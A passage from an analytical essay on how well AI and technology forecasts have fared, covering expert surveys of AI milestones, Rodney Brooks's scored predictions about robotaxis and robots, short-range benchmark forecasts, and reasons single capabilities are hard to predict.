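The clearest surprise is the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America with problems that defeat most entrants. Researchers who gave years put even odds of success 35 years away, and those who gave probabilities saw a 5% chance within ten, so the forecast was poor under either framing. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that by July 2024 AI had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2025 the Chinese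 company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant had scored 90. The result came about 25 years ahead of the median date.

Whether AI could do the essay and translation tasks was disputed in 2023 and hardly is now. The essay has to pass plagiarism detectors, which look for copied text, and a chatbot's essay is usually not copied. Detectors of AI writing are a different tool and aren't part of the task. The translation only has to match the work of a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. A program can meet that standard even though a professional translator of novels may still do better than any program.

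The evidence for the 5 km race comes from a half-marathon. A two-legged robot made by the phone company Honor reportedly finished Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 in about 50 minutes, compared with a human record of about 57. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, while the fastest people need nearly 13. If the reports are accurate, the task became feasible almost exactly when the researchers who answered in years had given it a 50% chance of being feasible.

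The top-forty song is hard to judge because it only has to be "good enough to reach" the chart. An AI-generated country song topped a US chart of digital sales in November 2025, but that chart isn't the Top 40, and a few thousand downloads can be enough to top it. Whether a song becomes a hit also depends on promotion and the singer's fame. A blind test in which listeners compared AI songs with recent hits would probably be fairer than the chart.

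StarCraft and Angry Birds, by contrast, are disputed because hardly anyone is still working on them. DeepMind's StarCraft program used data from the game instead of a video of the screen, and the company limited how fast it could act so that it couldn't win by speed alone. A lab that tried could perhaps finish the StarCraft task within a year. Angry Birds had the highest ten-year probability of any task on the list, 90%, but no leading lab seems to have made a serious attempt at it. When nobody attempts a task, the lack of a result is only weak evidence that it is infeasible.

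That excuse doesn't apply to laundry, because several companies are trying to automate it and have every reason to publicize success. The 2016 task requires speed as well as successful folds. The French towel-folding robot and the home robot Isaac 0 are both slow, and the Sunday Robotics figure covers only successful folds. The public evidence doesn't yet show a robot that folds a wide range of clothes at a shop employee's pace, though one may not be far off.

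The LEGO task is rated "not met", though with less certainty. Robots can put bricks together, but the task requires them to assemble any set, including those with thousands of small pieces that fit in only one way, and to do so without hardware designed for the purpose.

Among the researchers who gave probabilities, the average ten-year chance was 40% for the seven tasks marked as met and 60% for the other five. In this group, the tasks that seemed more likely did worse. But the twelve tasks are not a random sample, and they include several that people discuss because they were surprising. A fair ten-year score would need all 32 tasks, several independent assessors and a framing chosen in advance.

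### What came early and what came late

By 2023, Levermore had already noticed that AI was progressing faster than forecast at producing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. He judged that AI had met all three tasks that involve answering questions in ordinary language, as well as the Python task and the task of explaining moves, although the forecasts for four of those five reached even odds only at ten years. He judged that it had met one of the seven tasks that involve playing a game and none of the three for robots.

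The 2026 evidence adds mathematics to the tasks that AI achieved earlier than forecast. Robots can now apparently run faster than the best human runners, but the robotics tasks still behind the forecasts, folding and assembling, require hands. "Robotics" was therefore too broad a category to describe the pattern.

The games are weaker evidence of lateness than they seem. Poker came about on time, and Atari came early by every version of the forecast. Several of the others, including Angry Birds and StarCraft, may be late mainly because labs moved on to language models. The survey's instructions were to ignore whether a lab would choose to do a task, so a loss of interest shouldn't count against the researchers' forecasts. But an assessor can't reliably distinguish a loss of interest from a real technical obstacle.

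### How the later surveys moved

Later surveys show whether researchers corrected these errors as evidence accumulated. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group, received 296 usable responses, and repeated 18 of the tasks. This time they asked when someone would achieve a task and make it public, which is much easier to check than when the task would be feasible.

That change should have made the dates later, since a lab has to choose to do the work. Yet 13 of the 18 forecasts moved earlier. The date moved up 29 years for the Putnam competition, 25 for a New York Times bestseller, and 12 for publishable mathematical theorems. By 2019, researchers had corrected much of the error about mathematics, well before any system came close. They also moved the date for Angry Birds in the right direction, making it two years later.

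The 2019 respondents did less well on the Atari games, a task that was nearly finished. Five or six months before DeepMind announced its result, they gave even odds that AI would complete the task by 2024. They were closer than the 2016 group, but they still expected to wait more than four years.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran two more rounds, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that nearly all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, and on average they moved one year earlier. This is a rather small change, given how many of the tasks involve writing or answering questions.

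In the new surveys, however, the forecast dates were later than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared, and earlier for the other three. These later dates don't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about AI during years of rapid progress.

Part of that shift was unavoidable. The combined 2016 forecast for laundry reached even odds in early 2022, so any answer in October 2023 had to be later, even from someone who thought a robot could already do it. The later surveys also kept every task from 2016, including those that AI had arguably achieved. Poker was still on the list in 2023, four years after Pluribus. A respondent who knew about Pluribus could answer "zero years", but that would still be later than the date forecast in 2016.

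Some respondents apparently didn't know what AI could already do. One reader of Levermore's article complained that researchers in the 2022 data still placed several tasks about five years away, including some that ChatGPT managed a few months later and at least one that AI had clearly achieved before the survey. Each respondent answered questions on roughly four tasks picked at random, and publishing in one part of machine learning doesn't guarantee knowledge of the others.

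The framing effect also persisted in 2022 and 2023, when respondents again gave systematically later forecasts if asked for probabilities instead of years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues take this and the wide disagreement among respondents as signs that AI researchers do not forecast accurately across the survey's range of questions. They still think researchers' knowledge of the technology puts them among the people best placed to make informed guesses. The 2016 results are compatible with that view, but they give an assessor little reason to trust such guesses about any single task.

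## Forecasters who promised in advance to be scored, 2018 to 2026

In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, put dates on dozens of events in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Unlike the researchers in the 2016 survey, who had no part in scoring their own answers, he promised to review his predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. He complained in the same post that people were making wild predictions about AI with no responsibility for being right or wrong.

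He has kept the promise so far, publishing eight yearly scorecards by January 2026 and leaving the original post unedited, typos included. Most of the old technology panels did less, and their organisers rarely checked the forecasts.

Each event has one or more of these labels:

- "No earlier than" a year (he writes NET) means that it will not happen before that year.
- "By" a year means that it will have happened by the end of that year.
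- "Not in my lifetime" means that it will not happen before 2050.

A few events have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date. No event has a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the lists or check their calibration. Brooks instead colours each date once he considers it settled: green if it was accurate, red if too pessimistic and blue if too optimistic.

### Dates that can fail in only one direction

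A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so it stays correct even if the event happens thirty years later or never. Brooks, for example, forecast that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) called himself "technically correct". He admitted that he had expected such lanes to be the way to get driverless cars onto freeways safely, and that nobody seemed to be working on them.

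Brooks is aware of the problem. His rules let him recolour an old "no earlier than" date in pale blue, for "too optimistic", if the event still hasn't happened years later. He did this to his freeway lane forecast in 2022. But the rules don't require it, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) mentions only that case.

Another example is Brooks's 2018 forecast that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and using the toilet, would arrive "no earlier than 2028". Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, marks this as correct and adds that the real date is much further away. A forecast of "no earlier than 2060" would get the same mark today, so the marks can't distinguish a forecaster who was nearly right from one who was wrong by decades.

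The tables contain 23 "no earlier than" dates of 2028 or before. By January 2023, he had marked only one date of any kind as too pessimistic. He had predicted that venture capitalists would not realize before 2021 that a start-up needs more than "X + Deep Learning", and he blamed the error on his frustration with them. Someone who had written 2050 for all 23 would still be right about most of them, so the record is less impressive than it looks.

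The claims were still informative, because they contradicted what other people were saying at the time. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a 2017 list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, mostly from company executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's assessment none of those had come true, even late, so "not yet" was correct. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat all the ones that existed by the end of that year, and none did.

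Some of the claims also ran a real risk of failing. Brooks had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and people on social media called him a pessimist. In the third quarter of 2022, the electric share was 6% and sales were growing by 68% a year. Brooks calculated that this growth would bring the share to 28% in 2025, and that even 50% a year would bring it to 30% in 2026 and prove him wrong. Growth then stalled, and the share for 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right by a wide margin.

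### The "by" dates on their own

A "by" date is a harder test because the forecast fails if the event comes late. Brooks gave ten such dates, and by his reckoning eight are now settled.

| Event | "By" date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Academics start to discuss the limits of deep learning | 2017 | Met |
| The technical press reports on those limits | 2018 | Met |
| A private company launches people on a suborbital flight | 2018 | Met, December 2018 |
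| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | 2020 | Met, according to Brooks |
| A US booster carries people into orbit | 2021 | Met, May 2020 |
| A second US company does the same | 2022 | Missed |
| Suborbital tourist flights run more than once a week | 2026 | Missed, called early |
| People agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2027 | Met in 2023, according to Brooks |

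Six out of eight is respectable, but two of the six are weak. He published the 2017 item on the first day of 2018, with a note that it was already happening, so it was hardly a forecast. He also predicted stories in the popular press that the era of deep learning is over, but his main evidence was a milder article in The Economist about people coming to understand AI's limitations. Without these two, he has four out of six.

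Brooks writes that he was too optimistic about suborbital flights. Of the two companies in the business, Virgin Galactic had stopped flying to build new vehicles, and Blue Origin announced a two-year pause in January 2026 to concentrate on landing people on the Moon. Tetlock's experts would have called that an outside shock, but Brooks writes that external events happen all the time. He applied the same standard in 2021, when he refused to let other forecasters blame Covid for their misses, arguing that people who predict too optimistically have underestimated exactly this sort of uncertainty.

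Hardly any of the settled "by" dates concern what a robot or an AI system can do. The nearest thing is a conversational agent that remembers long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns. Its entry reads "Deployed systems: 2025", with no label at all. As a "by" date it is a miss, on his view that language models still lack a proper lasting memory. As a "no earlier than" date it would be correct on the same facts. He treats it as a miss. (An assessor could even call it a hit, since some chatbots were keeping notes on their users between conversations by then.)

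### The next big thing

His most striking success concerns language models. In 2018 he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said that researchers were already working on it and had published papers about it. ChatGPT became a public sensation at the start of that window. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper behind its design, appeared in June 2017.

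Brooks acknowledges that he did not know the next big thing would be language models. A year before he declared the forecast correct, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. In January 2021 he had likened GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to a Ouija board and written that its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. A reader replied that he should at least address how such models improved as they grew. Brooks was therefore right about the date, though he had dismissed an early version of the technology that fulfilled his forecast. He calls the date lucky and explains that his forecasts were about how fast ideas, hype and deployment move, not about particular inventions.

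The forecast was about something "beyond deep learning", but language models are deep neural networks, so on a strict reading it hasn't come true yet and has until the end of 2027. Most people would probably accept language models as the next big thing, but counting them is a generous reading by someone who reads other items very strictly.

### Has the driverless taxi arrived?

Brooks made several forecasts about driverless taxis. He predicted that a service with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours would come to a major US city no earlier than 2021. The scorecards for 2020 and 2021 give this date as 2022, which doesn't change his verdict. He predicted that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032. The table shows his verdicts as the services grew.

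| Scorecard | Service | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Waymo, in a suburb of Phoenix, for approved riders | Not driverless, because remote staff watch every ride |
| 2021 | The same service, now open to the public | Not driverless, for the same reason |
| 2023 | Cruise, in parts of San Francisco at night | "Truly driverless", but slow and losing money |
| 2024 | Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco | Not driverless, because Cruise had admitted that people intervene |
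| 2025 | Waymo in San Francisco | Looks like the 2032 item eight years early, but people are still involved |

Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing" for products that look like what he said would take much longer but differ from what companies had promised. He argues that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human input after someone told it where to go. Waymo's cars get help from remote staff, reportedly every mile or two in his 2025 account and every few miles in his 2026 account. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

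He thinks this matters because the economic case for driverless taxis was that nobody would have to pay a driver. Remote staff cost money, which makes it harder to expand to new cities. His best evidence that the service depends on remote staff comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm the safest choice. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, leaving stationary cars blocking junctions.

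Brooks stated this condition a year after his forecast, but before Waymo offered rides without a driver on board. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) reproduces his comment of 1 January 2019, which said that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely".

The 2018 text supports a literal reading because it specifies a driverless taxi service in a major US city and doesn't mention remote staff. Waymo's cars have no driver and carry paying passengers around San Francisco. The 2019 comment doesn't clearly exclude these cars either, since Brooks concedes that the remote staff don't steer, brake or accelerate. They give advice, such as telling the car to go around a truck that isn't going to move. Ordinary taxi firms also have dispatchers and tow trucks. Brooks had also described a Cruise car as truly driverless after riding in it three times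 in one evening, even though he already knew that such companies used remote staff.

His list contrasts "arbitrary" stops with fixed ones like those of a bus, and Waymo's are much closer to arbitrary. A literal reader might still side with him, because Waymo chooses where to stop and rarely drops him at his own house. In August 2026 it left him somewhere else even after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support.

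The 2032 forecast looks too pessimistic as written. A city service that works like a taxi for the passenger arrived about eight years early, though no such service yet runs without ever needing remote help. Brooks's distinction is real, and he would have been right if he had written it into the forecast. But outsiders can't easily apply it, because the companies don't publish how often their staff step in. After the power cut, Waymo said it was updating its cars to handle outages more decisively. If requests for help gradually become very rare, nobody outside the company will be able to say in which year the service became driverless by his definition.

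The meaning of "flying car" has changed too, but in a way that tempts companies to claim success. In 2018 it meant a car that could drive on roads and also fly. Companies now use the phrase for electric helicopters with many rotors and often no wheels. Brooks holds them to the older meaning, and under it his date of "no earlier than 2036" has held so far. A journalist needed seven days of training to try a one-seat machine priced at $190,000, which may fly only over water or private farmland, so most people wouldn't consider it a car under either definition.

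### The house-cleaning of July 2026

On 26 July 2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, announced the end of the long tables. He settled seven more dates early, so that none before 2030 remained open. One was the missed date for suborbital flights. The other six were "no earlier than" dates that he marked as correct:

- no big city bans human drivers from a large area before 2027
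- electric cars stay below 30% of US sales before 2027
- no regular orbital flights for paying customers before 2027
- no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028
- no deployed robot for the physical care of the elderly before 2028
- no deployed robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house before 2028

The last three still had about 18 months to run, but calling them early is probably safe. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to quintuple that number in 2027. Brooks also says no one has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of the care tasks. But home robots beat Benjie Holson's household challenges within months, which is a reason to be careful with early verdicts in robotics. If a parcel robot does go into service in 2027, Brooks should reopen the item.

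For the 50-city forecast, he relaxed his rule and counted services with remote staff. This was generous, because it made the forecast easier to prove wrong, but he did it when the forecast was already almost certain to hold under the relaxed rule. That relaxed rule would make his 2032 taxi forecast wrong. He counts only six of the seven car forecasts dated 2031 or later as open, which suggests that he has already closed the taxi forecast. Closing it as correct would be premature even under his strict definition, since a taxi that needs no remote help could still appear before 2032.

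Nineteen forecasts remain, five of them "not in my lifetime", and he will return to each when its date comes up. His yearly posts will otherwise follow five newer claims about the decade from 2026 through 2035. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, first posted them in 2025:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly instead of running general calculations.
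- Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the US, and the rate of human intervention will decide whether they make money.
- The dexterity of deployed humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be close to people unless someone invents new mechanical systems.
- Alternatives to today's artificial neurons will appear, but no clear winner will emerge by 2036.
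- Useful language models will be able to explain which data led to an answer, and other mechanisms will keep them boxed in.

The five claims share an end date but don't date any particular event, and most will be harder to score than the old ones. Brooks says that dexterity may improve markedly in ten years and still be pathetic. He also expects the term "humanoid robot" to drift, first to machines with wheels for feet and later to ones with three arms or suction cups. An assessor in 2036 will have to decide what counts as a humanoid and how good a robot hand can be while still counting as pathetic. The 2018 forecast that dexterous robot hands would be generally available between 2030 and 2040 was vague too, but it would at least be wrong if they arrived either too early or too late. The claim that only Waymo and Zoox matter is the easiest to test, because it would fail if another company,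 such as Tesla, came to dominate the business.

Brooks expects slow change because he thinks people confuse different speeds of development and deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, software typically takes another twenty or more to spread, and hardware takes longer still. Reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years. He first saw a talk about a self-driving car in 1987, and in August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader asked whether generative AI might be compressing these cycles, he replied that people always think this time is different. The warning is fair but doesn't answer the question. Shorter-term forecasts provide at least some evidence on it.

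### Grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* describes very fast change, whereas Brooks tries to lower expectations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario in April 2025. It gives a timeline in which companies automate AI research, which then speeds up AI progress. When the group graded the early part, it estimated that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In a later grading, it raised the estimate to about 75%.

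A pace of 75% means the world took twelve months to cover what the scenario covered in nine. This is more informative than a count of hits and misses because it shows how far off the scenario was. Unlike a "no earlier than" date, the scenario can also prove either too fast or too slow. But pace is a lenient test of dates. An event the scenario places 24 months after publication would arrive after 32 months at a pace of 75%, and after 37 months at 65%. Someone checking dates would call both a miss. Even Fye's team, who allowed a delay of 30% of the horizon, would have required a pace of at least 77%.

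An average pace can also hide large differences between measures. If one runs at 120% and another at 30%, the mean is 75%, although neither moved at close to that pace. Pace works best for quantities such as benchmark scores, because a specific event in the story that never happens has no pace.

The more serious difficulty is in extending the figure to later years. Although the first year ran at 75% of the predicted pace, the rest of the story won't necessarily take a third longer, because it depends on AI systems speeding up AI research. The later events could come many years late, or not at all, if that feedback is much weaker than predicted, and progress could catch up with the predicted timeline if it is stronger.

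### What forecasters expected of 2025

A survey by the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were hardly typical of the public. The survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research:

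| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI considers the median forecasts mostly good, except on Cybench. They were far better than assuming no change, but they look less accurate when expected gains are compared with actual ones. Forecasters expected a 16-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose 9 points, and a 27-point gain on Cybench, where scores rose 47.

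The excellent result for FrontierMath was also partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

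Even a benchmark can change within a year. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and later updated about a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The end-of-year score was therefore for a rather different test than the one people had made forecasts about.

Forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even tripling a better starting figure of $6.4 billion, which was the top of the growth rates many respondents mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers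 or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The revenue result is some evidence against Brooks's view of deployment, because even a group that expected rapid progress underestimated how quickly customers would start paying. But it doesn't refute his claim that firms take decades to reorganise their work around the technology, since revenue can grow nearly fivefold in a year from a small base before most firms have done so.

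The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to show much. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. A question that depends on one company's rating system can become void within months, and the risk is greater over ten years.

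Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, and the average was almost exactly 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. The forecasters' confidence was about right on the benchmarks and too high on revenue. But everyone answering a question was forecasting the same outcome, so all the revenue ranges together are only one test of the group.

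### Other forecasts with short horizons

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them itself in the following edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 59% if they are excluded, and 67% if they count as hits. The dispute between Karnofsky and Luu over near misses therefore applies even to one-year forecasts, which are graded while memories are fresh and most of the evidence is still online. Because the predictions carry no probabilities, readers can't tell whether 48% is better or worse than the forecasters expected.

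A Metaculus tournament on AI progress collected probabilities in advance, and an analysis of it found no effect of the forecast horizon on accuracy. That is mildly encouraging, but the longest horizons were only a few years. People may also choose different subjects when they write long-range questions than when they write short-range ones, which could hide a real decline in accuracy over longer horizons.

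Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast progress in the game StarCraft and named the measure he would use to score the forecast. He later used that measure to decide whether he had been right. Levermore, by contrast, changed the verdict on the 2016 survey's StarCraft task after a reader objected. Naming a measure in advance leaves less room to dispute the score, though it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right.

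### From one year to ten

Short-range results are good evidence about a forecaster's habits. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the answer 58% of the time after one year is unlikely to become better calibrated over ten. The results also arrive soon enough for forecasters to learn from them, and they show which questions are badly written while people still remember what the questions meant.

One-year results are much weaker evidence about who is right in the long run. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The groups disagree by years or decades about the survey's most important question, and a year of results could not show which is right. One reason, as Epoch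 AI points out, is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean for real work.

Errors also compound. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year. The same proportional error repeated every year would grow to a factor of about 600 after ten. Nobody should expect that, because growth this fast has to slow down, but one year's result isn't enough to tell when.

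Brooks's scorecards show how little we can learn from an early record. In January 2020, two years in, he had five green dates and no wrong ones. Three years later he had 14 green, one red and one blue, and his freeway lane forecast was pale blue. The argument about driverless taxis, the subject of one of his boldest forecasts, became serious only after that.

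## Why single capabilities are harder to forecast than trends

The researchers surveyed in 2016 judged the overall pace of AI better than they judged individual tasks, and Brooks foresaw a next big thing without knowing what it would be. Errors in forecasting specific capabilities have several causes, some of which make forecasters too hopeful and others too cautious.

### Many conditions at once

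A robot that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee needs hands that can grip cloth and a vision system that can make sense of a crumpled shirt. It also has to cope with clothes it has never seen, work quickly, and have a company or laboratory willing to pay for its development. Suppose each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of holding by the deadline, given that the ones before it hold. The chance of all five is

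0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

If a forecast robot will arrive only if five conditions hold, the chance of all five holding is only 59%, even at 90% each. The conditions don't have to be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A forecaster who checks them one at a time and finds each likely may well conclude that the robot is likely too.

A trend usually depends on fewer conditions than a single capability does. Computing can keep getting cheaper after one chip design fails, because engineers can switch to another.

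People also tend to find a story more believable when it has more detail, although each detail could turn out to be false. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that same suspension of relations.

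| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% |
| Russia invades Poland, and US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% |
| Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The longer version of each event can't be more likely than the shorter one, because it happens only if the shorter one does. Students made the same mistake when they estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second.

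Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Reading about the invasion may have reminded the second group of a way for relations to collapse that the first group hadn't thought of. In that case the first group's estimate was too low because they overlooked a possibility, not because they made a logical error. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group can't have taken "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion, because they never read about an invasion. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when the question asks for frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. That is less help in forecasting a laundry robot, since there aren't a hundred similar cases to count.

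People judge probabilities better when they can see that one event contains another. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students ranked possible results for a runner by likelihood. Nobody thought he was more likely to run a mile in under 4:00 than in under 4:06. But 76% ranked a sub-4:00 mile with a fast second half as more likely than at least one of its two components, a sub-4:00 mile and a fast second half.

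Multiplying the probabilities of conditions can also make a forecast too low. Suppose five laboratories try five different methods, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who forecast by imagining scenarios underestimate the chance of outcomes like this one, which can happen in many individually unlikely ways. A sceptic can also split any task into twenty conditions, give each a 90% chance, and arrive at 12%, but once the first ten conditions hold, the others are probably much likelier than 90%.

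### Ideas nobody has had yet

Some of the conditions may depend on ideas that don't exist when the forecaster makes the list. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. He reasoned that predicting future knowledge would mean already having it (McDonough 2021, *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*). Popper was mainly attacking theories such as Marx's, in which societies must pass through fixed stages.

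The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre applied the argument to inventions in his 1981 book *After Virtue*. Predicting a radically new invention in full requires inventing it. He imagines someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster explains the rim, the spokes and the hub, and has therefore already invented it.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody can know it now, but it doesn't follow that any such knowledge is coming. This is a good objection to Popper's claim of a strictly logical proof, but it matters little to a forecaster, because the article also accepts that the future will probably contain important knowledge that nobody anticipates.

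The same article mentions a more useful reply, which is that people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television, or moving pictures at a distance, without knowing how to build it. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. MacIntyre went further in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), arguing that social events lack the predictability that scientific explanation requires. Morrison (1972) rejected this in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, noting that it would make any social science impossible. The narrower claim about inventions doesn't have that consequence, and it is the one that matters for technology lists.

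Forecasters should usually be able to name a result, particularly one that many people want. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* argues, against Popper, that people's motives influence which knowledge they go on to acquire. The 2016 survey could describe success in the Putnam competition without describing the system that would achieve it. Kurzweil's forecast named two methods, neural networks and genetic algorithms, and genetic algorithms never became very important.

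Even when a forecast is about a result, the date is hard to predict, because researchers who don't know which idea will work have little basis for saying when someone will find it. This could be why the 2016 forecasts for the Putnam competition were far too late. A missing idea can also make a forecast decades too early, as has happened repeatedly with fusion power.

### Averages and single tasks

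A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its training loss measures how badly it does this on average. The loss falls very regularly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), in patterns researchers call scaling laws. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* how single abilities can still appear abruptly. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss barely changes. They compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

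One example is three-digit addition by GPT-3. No version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have seen no sign of progress. But the largest version is about thirteen times the size of the next largest, so the results don't show how sudden the change was.

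The advantage of an average is partly just statistics. Suppose a forecaster's errors on each of 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, the error on the average has a standard deviation of only 2 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, it becomes

20 × √(r + (1 − r)/100).

With r = 0.25, that is about 10 points, and adding more tasks hardly reduces it. A forecaster who misjudges the overall pace of AI over ten years will be wrong about many tasks in the same direction, so averaging will help less than it does over one year.

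#### Are the jumps real?

Wei and colleagues (2022) called abilities emergent if small models lack them and larger ones have them. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jump often comes from how researchers score the task. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. If it gets each digit right half the time, the whole answer is right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, the answer is right 33% of the time, and at 95% it is right 77% of the time. Steady progress on the digits looks like a leap in the answers because all five digits must be right at once. Similarly, a robot that depends on five conditions can be unlikely even if each condition is likely.

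This helps a forecaster who can measure the steady part, but the jump still matters because a user needs the correct sum and can't use one with four correct digits out of five. On long tasks, a small error in the forecast of per-step accuracy also produces a large error in the forecast of task success. A system that gets each of twenty steps right 85% of the time finishes 4% of its attempts without a mistake, while one at 95% finishes 36%.

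Changing the measure doesn't always remove the jump either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how many followed the simple curve that researchers often use,

y = a·exp(cx) + b,

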